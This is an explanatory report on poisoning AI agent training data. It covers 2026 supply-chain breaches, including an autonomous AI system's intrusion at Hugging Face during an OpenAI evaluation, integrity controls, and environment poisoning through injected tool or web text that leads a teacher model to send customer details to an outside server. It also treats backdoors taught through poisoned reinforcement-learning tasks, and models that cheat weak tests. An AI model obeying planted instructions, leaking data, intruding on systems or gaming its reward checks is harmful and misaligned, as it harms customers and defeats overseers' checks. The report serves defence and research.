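**Hugging Face** runs a large public repository of models and datasets. In July, a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the company's processing software and ran code on one of its machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder, an autonomous AI system, then reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible for the intrusion, which happened during an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering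 with public models or datasets. The case suggests that a file uploaded as training data could contain code that gives an attacker access to other users' training data.

| Incident in 2026 | What intruders read or copied | What intruders altered, by public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, March | Up to four terabytes, by the hackers' claim; customers' datasets unconfirmed | Nothing reported at Mercor; two releases of LiteLLM |
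| Hugging Face, July | Some internal datasets and credentials | No public models or datasets |
| Fireworks, October | Secrets, billing data, some datasets and incomplete weights | No datasets reported |
| Cursor, October | Agent traces, archived source code, support data | Cached copies of an extension |
| LiteLLM, October | Access tokens and other secrets | One release of LiteLLM |

The lack of reported poisoning is only modestly reassuring. Theft tends to be discovered because stolen files appear for sale or someone tries a stolen password. An altered trace gives no such signal, and a developer with no earlier fingerprint of its data has nothing to compare the current version with.

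### Public datasets that change after indexing

A public dataset can change without a break-in. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues first described this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture. The curator looks at the pictures when compiling the list, and developers download them from the same addresses months or years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from it. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

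Carlini and colleagues also described an attack called frontrunning, which relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit that article just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version. They estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents this way.

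One simple remedy is to include a fingerprint of each file in the index, so that the downloading software rejects any file that has changed. People making a snapshot can also save articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them. Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted the fingerprint check. The researchers also added support for the check to the most popular downloading tool. The check discards some good data, because a picture will fail it even if the website has only resized it.

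Public collections of agent traces usually contain the traces themselves, so expired domains matter less. The more likely problem is a malicious update. If the shop's training script always fetches the latest version of a public dataset, someone who takes over the maintainer's account could add a hundred poisoned traces on Tuesday and remove them on Thursday. Only developers who fetched the dataset in between would have them. The shop can avoid this by naming an exact version in its script and reviewing the changes before moving to a newer one, though the review is slow when an update contains thousands of traces.

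### Hashes and controls on storage

The fingerprint in these checks is a cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. For a set of 4,000 traces, the shop would compute

hᵢ = H(τᵢ) for each trace τᵢ, and then R = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₄₀₀₀).

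If R is the same on the day of training as on the day of delivery, nobody has changed, added or removed a trace. If R differs, the individual hashes show where. The computation takes seconds, so the difficulty lies in deciding who makes the hashes, when, and where to keep them. A sensible procedure would be:

1. The vendor hashes the traces as soon as it finishes them, and sends the list of hashes by a different route from the traces.
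2. The shop hashes what it receives and refuses the batch if the lists disagree.
3. The shop keeps the list where the people and programs that can edit the traces can't edit it.
4. Each later step, such as removing personal details, produces new hashes, and the shop records which input each output came from.
5. The training machine checks every hash immediately before it starts.

The procedure catches changes made in transit or in storage. It misses traces that an intruder altered at the vendor before the first step, because the vendor's hash will match the altered version. An infected machine at step four can also alter a trace while cleaning it and then produce a valid hash. The shop could repeat step four on a second machine and compare the results, but this works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, and filters that use a language model often don't.

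Write-once storage prevents users from changing or deleting a file for a set period. In its strictest form, it also stops administrators, so a stolen administrator's password is not enough to rewrite last month's traces. This protection conflicts with privacy when a customer asks the shop to delete their name and address from its traces. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with its own key and destroy that key on request, which leaves the file in place but makes that customer's data unreadable.

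Permissions can also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. A vendor only needs to add new files to an intake area, so its key need not allow reading or overwriting the files already there. The cleaning software needs to read the intake area and write somewhere else, and the training software only needs to read. Cursor's read-only bucket is some evidence that this helps, since the thief copied traces but there are no reports of any being changed. The theft also shows why the shop should remove credentials from traces before storing them.

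Keys should expire and should work only from expected network locations. The key behind LiteLLM's October compromise was still valid 136 days after the company exposed it. Cursor has since restricted more of its credentials by network location. Monitoring alone may be a poor substitute for these limits. David notes that Uber's alerts never fired when an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read Uber's data.

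### Valid signatures on malicious files

The shop can use hashes to check that a file matches a list, but an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the list too. The vendor therefore adds a digital signature to its list, using a private key that only it should hold, and the shop verifies the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record extends signing to a trace's whole history. It lists who or which model produced the trace, the task, the version of the practice environment, and what each later program did to the trace. Each party signs its own entry and includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle unnoticed.

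The October release of LiteLLM would have passed a signature check, because LiteLLM says the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. The attackers had redirected the release software to fetch code from their own repository, and the pipeline processed that code like any other release. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports a similar attack in June, in which attackers hijacked a build system's publishing credentials and released malicious packages under a Red Hat name. The packages reportedly carried valid attestations under SLSA, a standard for signed statements about how and where software was built. NSFOCUS is a security vendor summarising other companies' investigations, so its details are less certain than LiteLLM's account of its own breach.

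In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which the build system gets a temporary credential for each release. Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but it would not stop an intruder who controls the build system, as the June attack seems to have shown.

A signature on a batch of traces has the same limits. It will still be valid if an intruder used the vendor's signing system or an employee deliberately added the poison. It does rule out tampering by people who could reach the file but not the key, and it identifies the vendor whose data the shop should investigate. A provenance record is more useful if the shop compares its contents with the expected values. For example, if LiteLLM's users had received a record naming the source repository, anyone who checked that field could have noticed that the repository was unfamiliar. The shop should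 also record when each batch arrives, because dates can be forged. NSFOCUS describes a malicious code change that attackers backdated to 2020 to avoid checks on recent activity.

### Approval by two people

A two-person rule requires one person to propose a change to the training set and another to approve it. LiteLLM had a strong version of this rule for its releases. An engineer started each release, and an account that worked only from a physical device in the office approved it. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. The attackers had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

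The controls did cause the attackers some trouble. The attackers first failed to get a change to the release software approved, because few accounts could approve changes there. They then used the organisation owner's token to switch off the restriction, which left more conspicuous log entries. Jensen and Wang concede that the same token could also have removed the device requirement if it had still been in force.

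The shop's second approval should therefore depend on something an intruder can't copy from a computer, such as a hardware key, and no single account should be able to change the approval rule. If someone does change it, the shop could hold the next training run for a day while a person finds out why. Such rules slow down honest work, which is why LiteLLM had relaxed its own.

Waiting is also a useful defence against compromised libraries. PyPI or the developers removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM within about 40 minutes in March and two hours in October, so a team that fixed the exact version of every library and waited a week before adopting a new one would have avoided both. According to LiteLLM, people who ran the official packaged version of its server in March were unaffected because that package used fixed versions of its components. In October the attackers published a malicious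 packaged version as well, so this did not protect anyone who took the newest one straight away. However, waiting a week also delays urgent security fixes unless someone reviews those separately.

### Audits, and withdrawing a supplier's data

Before signing a contract, the shop can check who can edit a vendor's finished traces, how the vendor verifies contractors' identities, and which outside companies and libraries it relies on. Such an audit covers the vendor's controls only at that time, and later efforts to stay secure may not be enough. LiteLLM tightened its security after March and was compromised again in October. The shop should therefore prefer questions whose answers it can test. It could ask for the hashes of a batch delivered six months ago and compare them with its own list, or ask the vendor to revoke a key and time how long this takes. David also recommends sending vendors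 as little data as possible and practising how to cut one off quickly.

Developers may learn of a breach late. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October. According to David's timeline, Uber heard on 9 October and Notion, another customer, on 2 November, nine days after the second break-in. In the meantime, developers could train an agent on suspect traces and deploy it, so they need to be able to reverse that decision.

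Suppose a vendor that supplied 400 of the shop's 4,000 traces reports a break-in. The shop would first stop accepting the vendor's files and revoke its keys. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks took a comparable step with its own service when it suspended self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets. The shop would then compare the 400 traces with hashes that the vendor made before the break-in. If they match, the intruder didn't alter the traces, and the shop can keep them. If there are no such hashes, or if the vendor can't say when the break-in began, the shop has to decide whether to discard traces that are probably fine or risk training on poisoned ones.

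Discarding the traces does not repair a model already trained on them, so the shop also needs a record of which batches went into which model. It can then return to an earlier version or retrain from the base model without the 400. If the suspect agent has since been used to teach another model, its traces are suspect too. This kind of search is difficult in merged public collections unless every trace is still labelled with its original source.

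Retraining a small agent is a nuisance, but retraining a large one could cost enough that the developer would be tempted to look for reasons not to do it. Saving copies of the model regularly reduces the expense, especially if the developer trains on the least trusted sources last, because it can then return to a copy made before it used those sources.

### What official guidance asks for

Official advice covers most of these controls. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which can include control over training data. It suggests that publishers provide cryptographic hashes and that downloaders verify them, to guard against domains that change hands.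 The taxonomy also uses "integrity" for a model's outputs, so an "integrity violation" does not necessarily mean altered files. It provides a shared vocabulary and surveys mitigations, but imposes no requirements on developers.

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give more practical instructions in *AI Data Security* (2025). They ask organisations to record where data came from in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, to check hashes during storage and transport, and to sign each authorised revision. They also recommend access controls, encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The document discusses split-view poisoning and frontrunning by name, two years after Carlini and colleagues described them.

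This guidance is voluntary, but following it might have helped in some of the 2026 incidents. Tighter access controls could have limited the damage at LiteLLM, where an experimental tool for running agents held a token with the organisation owner's full powers. Signed revisions alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attackers used the system that did the signing. These controls also cannot detect poison that was in a trace from the start. After environment poisoning, an honest vendor will hash and sign the corrupted trace, and every later check will succeed.

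## Web pages and tools that corrupt automatically collected traces

Environment poisoning corrupts a trace while the teacher is producing it. The attacker needs to control only a web page or a tool's output, and doesn't need a contract with the developer, a stolen password or access to the dataset. The teacher reads the planted text, follows the instructions in it, and then continues its task. The harness records the bad action along with the good ones, and the student learns them all.

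Boisvert and colleagues, who introduced the attack, write the poisoned observation as

o† = (o, t, j),

where o is the ordinary content of the page, t is the trigger and j is a set of instructions aimed at the teacher. The attacker chooses j so that the teacher will very probably respond with the malicious action a†. Security researchers call this part indirect prompt injection: planting instructions in material that a model reads in the course of its work. It becomes environment poisoning when a developer trains another model on the result.

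In environment poisoning, the teacher has no backdoor. In the attack described in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), by contrast, the attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, and the student inherits the backdoor through the teacher's supervision. A developer can reduce that risk by getting its teacher from a publisher it trusts, but environment poisoning can work on any teacher that sometimes follows instructions in untrusted text.

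### From the planted text to the student

Suppose the shop's teacher calls a parcel-tracking tool that another company runs, and someone there adds instructions to the tool's replies. The number of poisoned traces that reach the training set is then roughly

N × v × c × s,

where N is the number of sessions the teacher runs, v is the share of sessions in which it meets the planted text, c is the share of those in which it complies, and s is the share of the resulting traces that get through the filters. If any of these is close to zero, the attack fails.

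A tool provider can reach the teacher more easily than a website owner can, because the same tool may reply in every session, while the website owner depends on the teacher visiting the site. Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker with a large pool of sites, which would improve the odds that a pipeline picking live sites from an index would choose one of them. They did not test this step. In their web experiment, they used a testing framework called DoomArena to insert the text into pages the teacher was already visiting.

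Compliance, c, depends on the teacher's judgement, on whether the text appears in what the teacher reads, and on whether the harness accepts the malicious action. Many agents receive a simplified outline of a page instead of its full code, and the outline may leave the text out. Boisvert and colleagues gave their web agent an action that the original agent lacked, a call to an outside server. They argue that such calls are natural for web agents, and many newer agents do combine clicking with direct calls to other services. Without that action, the attacker would have to find another way to send the data out.

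The filters, which determine s, mostly screen out poor work, as the shop's success-only filter does. A trace in which the teacher follows the planted text can therefore pass if the teacher still finishes its task.

After training, the attacker gains nothing unless the student encounters similar text once deployed. This is likely with the tracking tool, because the shop's finished agent will probably call the same tool its teacher did. With a web page, the attacker must either wait for a user's agent to visit it or place the text on other pages that agents read.

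### What the experiments found

In the customer-service experiment, the attacker controlled one tool, which appeared to keep compliance records. Its replies contained instructions to send the customer's details to a remote server. The teacher's sessions produced 4,000 traces, of which 200 were poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues finetuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the shop's small model, on all of them.

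The web experiment used a more elaborate pipeline, based on an existing method called NNetNav. Hundreds of explorer agents, each with a different personality, browsed websites without an assigned task. All of them ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. After every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another copy of the model read a summary of the explorer's actions and wrote a goal that would explain them. A further copy scored how well the actions fit that goal, and the pipeline kept only the high-scoring traces.

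A poisoned trace therefore had to get past two model judges. The pipeline produced about 54,000 observation-action pairs, of which 1,242 (2.3 per cent) were poisoned. That count depends on both how often the teacher complied and how often the filters let poisoned traces through, so it can't show which mattered more. Writing the goal after the trace was collected may have helped the attacker. A labeller that tries to explain everything an explorer did is unlikely to treat one extra call as a mistake, and a short summary might leave the call out. The student model was Llama-3.1-8B.

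| | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of training data | 5% (200 traces) | 2.3% (1,242 pairs) |
| Task success before finetuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after finetuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |
| Attack success before finetuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after finetuning | 100% | 91.7% |

Both amounts of poisoned data were well above those that had planted a backdoor when the researchers wrote the poisoned traces themselves. Task success again did not reveal the poisoning.

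Most of the evidence for the complete chain, from planted text to misbehaving student, comes from these two experiments. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) also describes poisoning the observations that a teacher collects, but it cites Boisvert and colleagues for the idea, and the two teams share several members.

### Whether this is only prompt injection

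At test time, Boisvert and colleagues showed the students the same injected text that had misled the teacher. The researchers note that, because the text contained explicit instructions, the students could simply have been falling for a prompt injection, as the teacher had. To test this, they also gave the text to the students before finetuning, which produced the 17 and 41 per cent in the table.

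The comparison supports the paper's fairly modest conclusion that an attacker can use environment poisoning to make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. Poisoning increased this vulnerability nearly sixfold in customer service and a little more than twofold on the web. Two guardrails that checked the finished agents' inputs and actions made little difference. On the web, the more effective one, LlamaFirewall, reduced attack success only to 84.6 per cent, and neither had any effect in customer service.

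The comparison doesn't show that the students had learned a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. The formula for the poisoned observation separates t from j, and the attack is most worrying if t alone can later set off the malicious action. The text planted on the web pages contained both a long, innocuous passage and the instructions. The test used all of it, so the result can't show whether the passage would have worked without the instructions. If it wouldn't, removing instructions from pages before the agent reads them would also disable the backdoor.

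There is some evidence that student models can learn to carry out injected tasks even when no injected instructions are present. Huang and colleagues took recordings of an agent carrying out such tasks, including deleting a file and transferring money, and combined them with triggers such as the user's location or language. Models trained on these traces performed the malicious action on nearly all triggered requests and almost never on others. However, the researchers assembled the traces by hand, so they did not test whether text planted on a web page would lead a teacher model to produce them.

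Boisvert and colleagues also have no control group finetuned on clean traces; they compare the poisoned students only with students that had not been finetuned. The web student completed only 0.6 per cent of its tasks before finetuning, perhaps partly because it struggled to write valid actions. Clean training might have made it better at carrying out any instruction it read, including an attacker's, or it might have taught it to stick to the user's task. It would be surprising if clean training alone took the customer-service student from 17 to 100 per cent, but it is less clear how much of the web student's increase was due to the poison.

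Even on the modest reading, the damage outlasts the injection because it is in the student's weights. If the tracking company removes the planted text, a teacher that obeyed it will behave normally again, but the student will remain more vulnerable until the shop retrains it, as will every copy the shop has given to other companies.

### How often a teacher would meet hostile text

Two groups have searched the public web for injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts.

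At that rate, a teacher that read 54,000 random pages would encounter less than one injection on average, compared with the 1,242 poisoned pairs in the web experiment. Most of the injections would also be useless for stealing information. The largest group was meant to make the model reading the page produce nonsense, and many others were instructions not to reuse the content or attempts to expose bots. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections, on ten pages, meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, even after adding results from two search services that index internet-connected machines.

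Google made a similar sweep of Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and experiments by individual site owners. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. But malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects both their number and quality to grow.

These counts are lower bounds. Neither sweep covers most social media or pages behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages. A site can also show hostile text only to visitors that look like AI agents, in which case the archive's crawler would have saved a harmless page.

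Accidental poisoning from the open web is therefore very unlikely at present, but the web-wide average is a poor guide to the risk of a deliberate attack. Someone who wants to poison the shop's agent will put malicious text in the replies of a tool that the shop uses, or in product listings on the shop's own site, rather than across the whole web. In those places, v could be anything up to 1.

### How often a teacher would obey

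Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow injections that people have published. They gave 13 models 100 pages containing such injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. When the page was plain text, the models followed the injections 3.9 per cent of the time, and the small models did so 8 per cent of the time. With the page's code, or a structured snapshot of what a browser displays, the rate was 1.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that structure helps a model notice that text is hidden or out of place. A developer who strips pages down to plain text to save money may therefore make the teacher easier to fool. However, the rate for page code was lower partly because long pages often exceeded a model's capacity and produced no usable answer.

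Those injections were mostly crude, and the models were writing summaries, not taking actions. Tests by AI companies, with skilled or automated attackers, are closer to what a teacher would face if attackers targeted it. In May 2026, attackers hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. For its successor, Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance improved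 again in the next model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of between 2.94 and 3.77 per cent for indirect attacks.

The teacher in the web experiment, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, so a developer with a current frontier model as its teacher should expect far less compliance. Whether this is enough depends on the other factors. Take the shop's 5,000 sessions, a tool that poisons every reply, a teacher that complies 3.77 per cent of the time, and filters that keep 80 per cent of traces:

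5,000 × 1 × 0.0377 × 0.8 ≈ 151 poisoned traces.

That is more than the 100 that were enough in the earlier experiment. If the planted text appeared in only one in twenty of the teacher's sessions, the number would be about eight.

The calculation treats each encounter as an independent draw, which may understate the risk. A published success rate is an average over many different attacks, most of which fail. An attacker who can use the same model as the shop's teacher can try hundreds of wordings and plant only the one that works best, so c might be far above the average. This is especially easy with an open-weight teacher, because nobody else sees the failed attempts.

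In coding tests, safeguards around Opus 4.8 reduced the success rate of single attacks from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent, according to VentureBeat. A developer whose own collection software calls the model directly may not get those safeguards.

### Defences during collection

The only defences Boisvert and colleagues tested against environment poisoning were guardrail models, and the best of these on web data still left 372 poisoned examples in the training set. The evidence for other defences comes from tests against ordinary prompt injection, or from reasoning about which step of the chain they interrupt.

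The shop could control what the teacher reads by collecting traces only on sites and tools that it hosts itself, as Microsoft did for part of the Fara-1.5 data. Outsiders can't write on a private imitation of an email service, so v falls to zero unless the builders copy in outside text. However, the imitations take work to build and lack variety, so a student trained on six tidy services may perform poorly on real ones.

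Saved copies of real sites cost less and don't change after they are saved, but they may already contain an injection. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the injected pages they had found in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a saved version from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection in that version, as did 93 per cent of those with a version from three months earlier. The main advantage of saved copies is that the shop can inspect each one carefully and then reuse it for thousands of sessions.

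An allowlist, which restricts the teacher to approved sites, requires even fewer resources. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so a list of well-known sites should help somewhat. But shopping and job sites had elevated rates even among some popular domains, and nearly 18 per cent of the injections in Common Crawl were in material the site's owner had not written, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Any list the shop drew up would include its own website, and with it every seller's product descriptions. A more useful list would record who can write each part of a page and exclude the parts that strangers can write, unless the task needs them.

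**Making the teacher harder to fool.** Paying for a more resistant teacher lowers c and requires no new software. The shop should test the teacher inside its own collection system, with its own tools and page format, because success rates vary so much between settings. It can also filter tool replies before the teacher reads them. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, call firewall-like filters between agents and tools promising. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have yet to combine the Huang team's method for removing backdoors with such filters or with CaMeL, a system that structures the agent's software to prevent prompt injection.

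**Limiting the teacher's network access.** Most collection tasks don't require the teacher to connect to arbitrary servers, so the team collecting traces can block all outbound traffic except to the services a task needs. This protects any real data in the session. But the harness will still record the attempted call, and a student finetuned on that trace will learn to attempt it too, perhaps on a live system where nothing blocks it. A blocked call should therefore raise an alarm, and the team should remove the session from the training data.

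The shop can also limit which actions the teacher can take. The web attack, in the form that Boisvert and colleagues tested, would have failed without the extra server call. Their agent's prompt forbade it to navigate to unlisted sites, but the rule didn't mention server calls. A limit in the harness's code is more dependable than one in the prompt, because the teacher can't be persuaded to ignore it. An attacker can still exploit the remaining actions, for example by getting the teacher to type a customer's details into a form on a permitted site. The shop also can't remove the teacher's ability to issue refunds if the student is to learn how.

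**Repeating the task with a substitute tool.** The shop could run each task twice, once with the real tool and once with a substitute that returns only the expected fields, such as a parcel's status and delivery date. If the teacher sends a customer's address to an outside server only in the first run, the tool's reply probably caused it. The shop should compare only actions with consequences, such as sending data, spending money or deleting something, because a model rarely takes exactly the same steps twice and comparing every step would raise constant false alarms.

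This is one of the few checks that work without anyone recognising hostile wording. It needs a clean copy, since text that appears in both runs will mislead the teacher both times. It also requires a second session for each trace. At the one dollar per task that Microsoft's team reported for its older pipeline, repeating 4,000 tasks would cost about $4,000. The shop could reduce this by repeating only the sessions that contain a consequential action. The method remains untested against environment poisoning.

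**Discarding whole sessions.** When the shop finds an injection in a trace, discarding the whole session is safer than deleting the injected text and keeping the rest. Deleting only the text could make matters worse, because if the malicious action stays in the trace, the student will learn to associate it with whatever else was on the page. This gives the attacker a backdoor with an innocuous trigger. Huang and colleagues trained their backdoors on traces much like these. Deleting the action as well is safer, but the teacher took its later steps with the attacker's instructions still in its context, and they may have influenced those steps in less obvious ways.

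It is simpler to discard the session and then look for every other session that used the same page or tool. The teacher's remarks are of limited help in finding these sessions. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models such as GPT pointed out the injection in about 25 per cent of responses, and small models in about 5 per cent. In six cases, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, so before counting a session as a success, the shop should check what the teacher did after pointing out an injection.

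Discarding everything does waste some useful data, because a session in which the teacher met an injection and ignored it could teach the student to do the same. The shop might keep a few of these sessions after a person has read them in full, but it would need to be sure that the teacher ignored every injected instruction, including the subtle ones.

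## Corrupted tasks and reward checks in reinforcement learning

Environment poisoning needs a teacher that takes the bad action, but reinforcement learning has no teacher. The shop collects a task (a customer's request for a refund), a working environment (a copy of the order database, with tools to read and change it) and a check that scores the model's own attempts, instead of finished traces. An outsider who corrupts any of these can teach the agent something that isn't in any of the traces the shop has bought.

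### How a reward teaches an action nobody demonstrated

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that task. Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

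Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle after 90 days, and the shop's policy allows 30. In eight attempts, the model declines six times and grants the refund twice. A correct check gives a reward of 1 for declining and 0 for refunding. A corrupted check does the reverse, perhaps because a contractor entered the wrong final state for the database.

| | Advantage of declining | Advantage of refunding | Chance of a refund after one update |
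|---|---|---|---|
| Correct check | +0.58 | −1.73 | 18% |
| Corrupted check | −0.58 | +1.73 | 34% |

The last column assumes that the chance of a refund starts at 25 per cent and that training takes one large step. Real steps are much smaller, but a training run has hundreds of them. The model first tried the refund by chance, and the reward from the corrupted check made it more likely to do so again.

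The formula also limits the attacker. If all eight attempts decline, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the task, so a bad check can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Rewarding rare behaviour strengthens it a lot, since a single rewarded attempt out of eight has an advantage of 2.65. But an action that doesn't affect the score, such as a leak during a properly completed refund, gains nothing on average. An attacker who wants to teach the shop's agent to leak therefore has to make leaking raise the score.

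### Task text, environment and check

Someone who writes only the text of tasks, such as a contributor to a public collection, has the least access. They can't change the score directly, but they can word a task so that the agent is more likely to take an unusual action and to succeed when it does.

Someone who controls part of the environment decides what the agent's tools return. Lai, Carlini and colleagues tested this in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), using a model that earlier poisoning had taught to consult an outside server. The server supplied correct answers and added a product recommendation. Training rewarded only the model's own words, but the model copied the recommendation into answers that scored well, so training rewarded the recommendation too. The share of its answers to new questions about 3D printers that mentioned the brand rose from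 7 to 68 per cent during training, and it still favoured the brand when it didn't consult the server. The same attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to repeat the advertisement.

Whoever writes the reward check has the most direct influence, because they decide what counts as success. A single vendor that sells tasks, replicas of business software and rubrics together may have all three kinds of access.

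### Poisoned tasks with an honest check

An attacker can succeed without changing the reward check. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, trained five open models on problems in maths, science or programming. They added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000, an average of about 2 per cent. Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, worded so that an attempt that refused the request also stopped before solving the problem. The check covered only the answer to the problem, so an attempt that complied could score 1, while a refusal scored 0.

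With the trigger present, the models trained on maths gave harmful responses at these rates:

| Model | Trained on clean tasks | Trained with 200 poisoned tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because a request counts as a success if any of eight responses is harmful. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones and solved about as many problems. The attack worked about equally well regardless of how much clean data was mixed with the 200 poisoned tasks, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage.

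The attacker didn't need access to the victim's model. The team chose its 200 tasks by testing candidates on other open models, and tasks chosen less carefully were much less effective.

The study examined language models that give harmful answers, none of which used tools during training. Guo and colleagues also ran two tests closer to agents' work, one on harmful agent tasks and one on malicious code. On these, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the poisoned tasks alone had an average attack success rate of 82 per cent, up from 22 per cent before training. A version backdoored by supervised finetuning reached 39 per cent, so the behaviour learned through rewards spread further beyond the training tasks.

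In both tests, however, the harmful request is explicit. The shop is worried about an agent that leaks an address while handling an innocent request from a customer, and the study doesn't show that poisoned tasks can teach this. A model will rarely leak an address by chance, so the task text would have to prompt the leak and make success depend on it. Such text would probably look odd to a reader. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs long instructions, which makes its triggers easier to detect than the short ones used in finetuning.

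The shop's check has the same weakness as the maths check. It only compares the final database with the expected one, just as the maths check only covered the answer and not the harmful text beside it. The shop could reasonably assume that the attack is possible and treat the success rates as unknown.

### Checks that reward the wrong result

The evidence about faulty checks comes from tests that were flawed by accident. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the fixes, the tests for 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8 per cent.

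Wrong fixes have also reached real training data. Rajan examined 873 traces used to train an open coding agent, each with a fix that passed its tests but differed from the reference fix. A model reviewed them and classified 6.9 per cent as plainly wrong. One of these fixes stopped a login service from requiring an encrypted connection and checking the signature method. Nobody planted it, but an attacker who wanted to teach an agent to write insecure code would want a test suite that passes such fixes.

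Two controlled experiments gave different results on how much harm a weak check does. In one, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, one with about three tests per task and the other with about 105 different tests per task. After 400 training steps, their scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but the model already made the same mistakes before training, and their share didn't grow.

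*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 256 faulty software tasks. Cheating was rare for the first 50 steps, then rose sharply, and by the end about two-thirds of attempts passed the tests by cheating. On new tasks with similar faults, the model cheated 83 per cent of the time.

The results probably differ mainly because Lu and colleagues first finetuned their model on 3,000 examples of cheating along with 8,000 honest ones. This made the model inclined to try shortcuts, which the rewards then reinforced. Many of the faults in their experiment could also be exploited with a general trick, such as reading the expected answers from a file, whereas a model learns little it can use elsewhere from writing a program that happens to pass three weak tests. A deliberate attacker would try to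 create the second experiment's conditions, so the first experiment's result shouldn't reassure the shop much.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a faulty reward affected ChatGPT across several releases. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent, but this didn't seem alarming. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin".

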